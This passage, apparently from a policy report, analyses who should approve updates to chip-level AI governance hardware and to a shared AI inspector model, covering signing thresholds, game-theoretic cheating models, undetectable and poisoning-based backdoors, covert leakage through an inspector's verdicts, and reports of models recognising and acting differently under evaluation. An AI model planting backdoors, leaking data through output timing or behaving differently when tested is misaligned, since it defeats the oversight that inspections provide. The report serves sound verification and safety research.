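Aarne and Petrie offer several partial remedies. Extensions could require more signatures, though that makes it easier to hold the system hostage. Devices could report which version they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and then run them in a hidden data centre. A more ambitious idea is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. They leave its details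 to further research.

### An example with five states

If *k* of *n* states must sign an update, any *k* of them can impose one on the rest. Blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, as it would have under Verisign's 2008 plan for the root key. Aarne and Petrie say *n* − *k* refusals are enough, which is one too few. If four of five states must sign, for instance, *n* − *k* is one, but a single refusal leaves four willing signers and the update goes through.

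Suppose five states have one signature each, and any three can extend the current version:

| Signatures needed for an update | States that can be overruled | Refusals that block an update | States that must sign both versions to keep the old one running beside the new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | None | 1 | 3 |

Under the four-of-five rule, a state with one reliable ally can block any update, but a state without allies can be outvoted. Under the five-of-five rule, any single state can block an update, but it cannot lock the chips, because three of the other four can keep extending the old version. In every row, it takes three states to lock the chips, since three refusals prevent an extension and are also enough to block an update.

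The last column shows another reason to require unanimity. Extending the old version takes three states. If three states can pass an update, the two that opposed it need only one of those three to help them extend the old version. If all five have to sign the update, extending the old version in secret would require three states to break a commitment they had signed.

Changing the number of states needed for an extension trades one risk for another. If updates must be unanimous and any *e* of the five states can extend, then *e* states can cheat together and 6 − *e* can lock the chips. The risks balance at *e* = 3, where either takes three states. Aarne and Petrie point out that with only three approvers, a majority is two, so any two could hold the third hostage.

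Three allies among the five could also act together. With a three-of-five threshold, they could change the rules whenever they liked. Even if changes required unanimity, they could lock everyone's chips.

An extension also does not fix security holes. If one state vetoes a patch, the other four can either keep running the faulty version or let their chips lock.

### Limits on future updates

Expiry would be less drastic if devices fell back on a *baseline ruleset*, a restrictive set of rules, instead of locking. The baseline would always allow small-scale computing, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because later updates could not take it away. States might then agree to majority voting more readily, since an outvoted state would still have some use of its chips. But a major state would probably not accept losing its most advanced AI research indefinitely. The baseline would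 also be hard to build, and nobody could patch a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

Devices could also refuse certain kinds of update no matter who had signed them, but such rules are hard to write. States could easily put "No update may disadvantage a particular state" in a treaty, but a chip cannot test whether an update meets that rule.

A *ratchet*, which lets rules become looser but never stricter, is easier to implement. In practice it only requires making updates voluntary, because owners will install the ones that give them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit an agreement that began with very strict rules after a major accident. It would be a poor choice for one that began with loose rules and might need to respond to new dangers. Owners could also decline security patches.

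The proposal even considers leaving out extensions and letting any approver stop everything, on the grounds that advanced AI affects everyone and should need everyone's consent. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered chips used for research but not those running services people already depend on.

### A processor from each bloc

Joint signatures are of little use if the device that checks them has a back door. States could reduce that risk by designing the device together, or by reviewing an existing design and making its designers justify every choice. For states that trust each other too little to do either, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would be useless unless the other had a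 matching one. Countries outside the blocs could trust the result as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude.

Something still has to compare the outputs, and both blocs have to trust the enclosure around it. The report proposes putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the system's cost, which Aarne and Petrie think would be tolerable.

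As with a two-of-two threshold, neither bloc can make the device approve something by itself, but a fault planted in either processor could lock the device. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several processors may increase the risk of sabotage. Updates would presumably have to reach both processors together, since a change to only one could make their outputs differ.

### Verification or binding rules

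States would need these arrangements mainly if the devices enforced rules. Aarne and Petrie lean towards a simpler agreement in which the devices only verify what their owners have done, and states respond to violations by other means. Updates could then be voluntary. Each signed statement would name the version that produced it, so the other states would see if a state had refused an update and could decide whether to accept its reports.

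Their main worry about binding rules is that one state could find a flaw that frees its own chips, then veto the patch. Its rivals would remain restrained while it raced ahead. Under a verification agreement, the rivals could drop their own restraint as soon as they detected the violation.

They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth *W*, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and whoever breaks the agreement first has a probability *p* of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement does not pay if

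*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

In their example *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, so cheating is worth more than complying only if *p* is above about 74%. If quick detection under a verification agreement limits *p* to 55%, cheating is worth 0.74, less than the 1 from complying. If a hidden flaw in a system of binding rules raises *p* to 80%, cheating is worth 1.08.

The result depends heavily on guesses. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is worthwhile above about 56%. Aarne and Petrie also admit that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than it is in the model.

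A serious objection to a verification agreement is that it leaves every state with a large stock of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could start a very fast race. Binding rules would be safer if a few hours of cheating could give one side a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025.

States may also prefer verification to joint signing because it is easier to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will probably want a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Under joint signing, a state with a veto over updates can block new rules but cannot remove existing rules from its own chips by itself.

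### Who approves changes in other proposals

Baker and colleagues are also wary of monitoring devices that can switch chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They describe a milder kind of licensing, in which a few of the inspected state's chips would issue licences to its other chips. The inspecting party would monitor all communication with the issuing chips, so it would know about every licence, but it could not refuse one.

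Under the proposal, all parties would use the same simple, jointly vetted design for monitoring devices outside the AI chips, and in many cases would keep the devices off the internet. Keeping them offline would stop a device from sending secrets to the inspecting party, and stop that party from sabotaging many devices with one message. Someone would presumably have to carry updates in by hand, which would give the host a chance to examine them first.

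*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a technical body that would update the verification methods. The body would sit under an Executive Council, at first consisting of only the United States and China, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

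The head of the technical body could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, such as the maximum size of a training run. Unless the Council approved the change within 30 days, the old limits would return. The chips would keep running, whereas a flexHEG without extensions would lock. The emergency power does not cover verification methods, which is a little odd, since a newly discovered flaw in the monitoring could be just as urgent.

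The draft also allows for chips that the Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably stop it from disabling their own chips.

Work from 2026 adds fairly little on who should approve changes. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal for operating licences that all or most of a group of governments would have to approve. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed agreements. Four include kill switches for chips and three include licences built into firmware, but Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out the institutions that would run them.

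### What exists so far

Joint signing itself is easy. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) describes a working version for robots, which can require the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator all to sign software before a robot installs it. Using three signatures instead of one increased the signed file that accompanies each package from 457 to 1,200 bytes, and checking a batch of 1,000 packages took about two and a half times as long. The designers considered merging the signatures into one to save space, but the signers would have had to generate their keys together.

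The hardware is much further behind. By April 2025 there was a flexHEG prototype that measured a chip's power use. Companies sold tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic processors, but AI chips give off far more heat. Petrie and Aarne also thought that state attackers could probably break even the best enclosures. The full combination of enclosure, guarantee processor and automatic rule checking was still a research plan, as were the baseline ruleset and the safeguard against double signing.

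Their plan would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Estimates for its parts range from about 40 person-years to more than 90, excluding the work of integrating them. They wanted the system ready for large data centres by 2027. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of significant progress" on security mechanisms built into AI chips, and expected good ones to take another two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the gap between commercial security features and ones that could withstand a state was still substantial, though narrowing.

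Existing chips are a further problem because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, they would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in flexHEGs would take about four to eight years from the start of the work to displace older chips in the most advanced AI development.

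## Could a key ceremony govern updates to a shared AI inspector?

Joint signatures would let rival states control which version of an AI inspector runs in their data centres. The states would still have to decide whether to sign each version, which is much harder with an AI model than with a list of root keys.

### What researchers have proposed

The closest idea to an inspector that discloses only violations comes from cryptography. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests that a machine learning model could serve as a "trusted third party" for two people who want an answer that depends on both their data but won't show that data to each other. They agree on a model, such as Google's Gemma, and on the only answers it may give, such as "first" or "second". The model must keep no memory of the data, and information must move through the surrounding system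 only along fixed paths that both sides can check.

Arms control may already have an example of a shared AI inspector. According to the website Sify, a Chinese AI system can distinguish real nuclear warheads from decoys by their radiation without revealing the warhead design to inspectors, and it was right 99% of the time in trials. The account is secondhand, and a high score on trial decoys is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a decoy built to fool it.

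Researchers considering who should run AI inspections have mostly looked to arms control rather than to ICANN. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a jointly governed technical secretariat that would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and request access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Uppsala University (2026) compares treaties under which states inspect each other, create a new inspectorate or use an existing one, and suggests a three-layer hybrid.

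Nobody seems to have proposed using a ceremony like the DNSSEC root's to govern updates to an AI inspector, so the example below is hypothetical and the argument about it is this report's own analysis.

### One update, from proposal to installation

Suppose several rival states have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, and an inspector model in each state's data centres checks for violations. A laboratory discovers that the inspector misses a large run if the owner splits it into thousands of small jobs that look like ordinary customer queries. The states' joint secretariat trains a new version to detect runs split this way. The update is a file of new weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves.

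Nuclear inspectors once had a similar blind spot. The International Atomic Energy Agency's older system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that failure drove governments to strengthen the system.

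A ceremony for the new weights might divide the work like this:

| Task | At the root | For the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Verisign sends its public keys for the next quarter | The secretariat sends the new weights, with the training code, training data and test results |
| Checking the content | A program checks each set of keys | Each state's laboratory tests the model |
| Hashing | PTI and Verisign compare the file's hash, and Verisign's representative usually reads it out | Each state calculates the hash on its own equipment, and delegates compare the results |
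| Witnessing | Volunteers, an auditor and anyone watching online | Delegates from every state and some neutral engineers |
| Signing | PTI's HSM, after three crypto officers help to activate it | Each state, with a key that it keeps at home |
| Installing | Verisign publishes the signed keys | The data centre's owner loads the file, and a monitoring device checks the hash and signatures before running it |

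The hash lets all parties confirm that they have the same file. Without it, the secretariat could send one state a version that leaked secrets and another a version that overlooked violations. The hash is also useful after installation. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests keeping a hash of inspected software so that inspectors can monitor it over the long term.

Separate keys would also prevent the secretariat from approving anything alone, though a group of states that met the threshold could still approve a version secretly. To prevent that, the devices could refuse any file until its hash had been on a public list for a week.

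The ceremony record would show who proposed and who signed a bad version, but it could not show which of them knew it was bad.

All this assumes that the monitoring devices do what their designers intended. Aarne and Petrie propose that independent testers take apart perhaps one in every thousand new devices. A batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices would have a 63% chance of being caught. That might deter a state from trying to hide a huge training run, but stealing a model may require only one compromised device, which would have a 99.9% chance of going undetected.

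### A file that nobody can read

A short program can check nearly everything that matters in Verisign's list of keys. But a model with ten billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes, and nobody can work out how it will respond to every input by reading the weights. The states have to run tests instead. Tests are good for measuring how often the inspector makes ordinary mistakes, but poor for finding a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer when the input contains a secret trigger. If one input in a trillion contains the trigger, a laboratory that tries ten million random inputs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. Five laboratories testing separately would raise the chance to only 1 in 20,000.

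Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, whoever trains a model can deliberately plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan.

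They describe two kinds of backdoor:

- The first works with any model and uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects the DNS. The altered model checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid signature from the attacker, and changes its answer if they do. Finding a trigger by testing the model would be as hard as forging a signature. The proof covers people who can only submit inputs and look at the answers, so somebody with the weights might notice the extra machinery.
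- The second withstands a full examination. The attacker uses the agreed training method and the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers that start the training. Even someone with the finished weights, the data and those random numbers cannot tell in any practical amount of time that the model has a backdoor. The proof rests on standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, and it covers two fairly simple types of model.

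This does not prove that a supplier could put an undetectable backdoor into a large language model and fool a well-equipped laboratory that has the weights. But a signature from such a laboratory would mean only that it had found nothing, and the two proofs make it hard to say how much assurance that gives. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

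Some obvious remedies for backdoors don't work very well either. A signature-based backdoor can survive if a state trains the model a little further. The state could add random noise to each input to spoil the trigger, but it would need to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who expected the noise could design around it.

### Backdoors taught by example

More recent work offers some hope about one common way to plant a backdoor, in which an attacker slips examples into the training data, each with a label showing whether the trigger is present. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who relies only on these labels cannot create a rule that is easy to plant but impossible to reconstruct.

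The argument is that if the training process can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same process. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model will not learn it and the backdoor will not work. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was designed to be unlearnable.

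The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which in practice come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. States deciding whether to sign an update to an AI inspector would be unlikely to have any. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or chooses the random numbers, and a supplier that controlled the whole training process could do both.

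The supplier's power over training may therefore matter more than the signatures afterwards. The states could reduce that power by choosing the random numbers for training together. Each state would pick a number and publish its hash. After all the hashes were published, the states would reveal their numbers and add them up. As long as one state chose honestly, the others could not control the total. A public ceremony suits this procedure, and might be more useful before training than after it.

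Goldwasser and colleagues consider something similar. The supplier would also have to prove that it had followed the agreed training method, and they point out that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method would also have to be standard, but if the states hired the supplier for its expertise, they would be relying on choices they could not make themselves.

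### Models that suspect a test

Even without a saboteur, a model may behave differently in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

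A model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act exactly as it would have anyway, so 96% is not a rate of cheating. Anthropic's own audit is more worrying. Anthropic looked inside the model and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

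These are general-purpose models, and a small inspector trained for one job might be unable to recognise a test. But catching clever disguises probably requires a capable model, and capable models seem to be the ones that recognise tests. The states could address part of the problem by planting fake violations in real data centres after installation, so that the inspector could not tell a test from ordinary work. They would also have to hide the fakes from the data centre's owner, which would be awkward because the owner supplies the data.

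### What the states could check

The software around the model is much easier to check than the model itself. It loads the weights, counts the signatures, feeds in the data and restricts the output. Engineers can specify exactly what each part should do and prove mathematically that the code does it.

Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A rival state would not have to trust Claude, because a separate program can check the proofs. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that this checker is small and verified, so it does not matter if the AI that writes a proof makes things up.

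EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show the code will not crash or misuse memory, but only for particular ways into the libraries, inputs of less than 64 megabytes, and a model of the computer rather than a real one. The states could aim to prove that the inspector's outer software never releases anything except one of two agreed words. They could not prove that the inspector catches every forbidden training run, because nobody knows how to state that claim precisely enough.

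Limiting the inspector's output is probably the best protection against leaks. If it gives one yes-or-no verdict a day, it can release at most 365 bits a year, so copying a 20-gigabyte model would take more than 400 million years. But a common type of encryption key has only 256 bits and could leak in less than nine months. A backdoored inspector would have to raise false alarms on about half of those days, and people would notice. However, a single false alarm on a carefully chosen day of the year could convey about eight bits, and Cankaya worries about leaks of that size. The verdict should also come out at the same time every day, because otherwise the timing could carry a message.

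Limiting the inspector's output does not protect against a backdoor that makes it overlook violations, because "no violation" is a permitted answer.

The states could also check where the weights came from. If the training process is exactly reproducible, any state can rerun it and see whether the resulting file has the same hash. Software developers call this a reproducible build. This check would expose a supplier that had edited the weights after training, but not one that had doctored the training data everyone used. Each rerun would cost about as much as the original training. Large computers also add numbers in slightly different orders from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding differences would change the hash. Engineers can force the calculations into a fixed order, but this usually slows them down.

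### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, taking it from a wallet whose transfers required approval from several people. The thieves had tampered with the web page the approvers used to review transactions. It displayed a routine transfer, but the transaction the approvers signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

Enough authorised people signed to meet the threshold. Another signer would have made no difference if that person had looked at the same page.

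The root ceremony only partly guards against this, because one laptop both displays the words and sends the data for signing. Rival states would do better to calculate the hash and sign at home, on equipment each had chosen. They might insist on it anyway. *If you can't trust, then verify* argues that chips trusted by both sides are "(likely) a non-starter", because each side would fear that the other's spies had interfered with the design.

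With separate equipment, each state can be confident that it is signing the file its laboratory tested. Bybit's approvers would have refused to sign if they had seen the true transaction, because anyone who could read it would have understood what it did. But a state's delegate would see only a hash, even on a screen that worked correctly, and would still have to rely on the laboratory to know what the model does.

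### States in place of volunteers

Unlike the volunteers in the root key ceremony, a state's delegate would follow their government's instructions. The calculations that assume a few dishonest people among many honest ones would no longer make much sense, because every approver might have the same reason to cheat.

States have some advantages as approvers. They can afford laboratories and intelligence services, and they care about the result. Rivals also have a long history of inspecting each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 inspection arrangements from 1959 to 2015 and finds that inspection between states was common throughout. Permanent bodies ran only 21% of the arrangements, but they handled nine of the 13 that involved challenge inspections, which take place when someone suspects a violation. This gives some support to having a secretariat investigate while states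 control the updates.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem. IANA can broadcast a ceremony because nothing it shows helps an attacker. Publishing an inspector's weights would let anyone test ways to fool it on a private copy until one worked. The states could publish the hash and signatures and keep the weights secret, but the approvers need the weights for their tests and are also the parties under inspection. Giving them more ability to test the inspector would also make it easier for them to learn to evade it.

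As a compromise, each state's laboratory could test the model in a sealed room, with a limited number of queries. That would make evasion harder, but it would also restore the conditions under which Goldwasser and colleagues' first kind of backdoor is undetectable. The states would have to decide whether they feared evasion or backdoors more, and a state that was planning to cheat could cite legitimate reasons when it argued for full access.

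Updates to the inspector would often be urgent too. PTI has weeks to spare if a ceremony fails, but a blind spot in an inspector becomes dangerous as soon as anyone discovers it. Proposing a fix would reveal the blind spot to every approver, and any of them could exploit it until the update took effect.

Finally, there was little to gain from stealing the root key, whereas a state that secretly escaped an AI agreement might gain a military or economic lead. States also had a strong motive to cheat on nuclear arms control, and its best inspection systems have no known major failures. But those inspectors mostly counted and measured physical objects, using tools that, unlike an AI inspector, could not be retrained to give different results.

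### Better safeguards and their costs

The most promising answer to the backdoor problem is to use two inspectors, trained separately by rival blocs. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for processors, with the device locking if the two outputs differ. Two AI models would disagree fairly often even if neither had a backdoor, so the states would need a less strict rule.

Suppose, for illustration, that each inspector misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful work, and that their mistakes are independent:

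| Arrangement | Violations missed | Lawful work flagged | Violations missed if one inspector is sabotaged to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| Two, with a report if either finds a violation | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Two, with a report only if both do | 19% | 0.01% | 100% |

If a finding by either inspector is enough to trigger a report, a state gains little by sabotaging its own model, because its rival's model can still find the violation. This works even if nobody detects the backdoor. But the states must pay for two inspectors and investigate twice as many false alarms, and each can use its own model to harass the other with accusations. Each must also let its rival's model examine its data, which makes the limits on output even more important. The 1% figure is also optimistic, since two models trained on similar data will tend to miss the same disguised violations.

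Separate testing by each state is cheaper and would catch careless mistakes. But small states would have to use a larger ally's laboratory, so their signatures would add almost nothing to the ally's.

A delay between signing and installation would give everyone longer to look for problems. The root's operators waited 21 months before using a new key, but a fix for a known blind spot in the inspector could hardly wait that long. Rechecking old records, as Cankaya suggests, would make a delay of a few weeks less harmful because violators would still get caught later. That is good enough unless a few weeks of cheating could bring a decisive lead. However, the owner would have to store a great deal of data, which any state worried about theft would dislike.

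The states could also have a right to keep the old version, much as resolver operators can refuse a new root key. But refusing a root key hurts only the operator's own customers, whereas a state that refuses a better inspector may be protecting its own violation. The others could treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion and stop relying on that inspector's reports, but they could not tell a cheating state from an honest one that had found something alarming in the update. A fair compromise might let the state run both versions side by side for a fixed period while it explained its objection, though a state that objected because the new version leaked secrets would not want to run it at all.

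The states could rely less on the inspector. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of verifying an AI agreement, three technical and three based on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An engineer who knew about a secret training run could still report it even if the inspector had a backdoor. The methods based on people need relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work, since much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. States will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.
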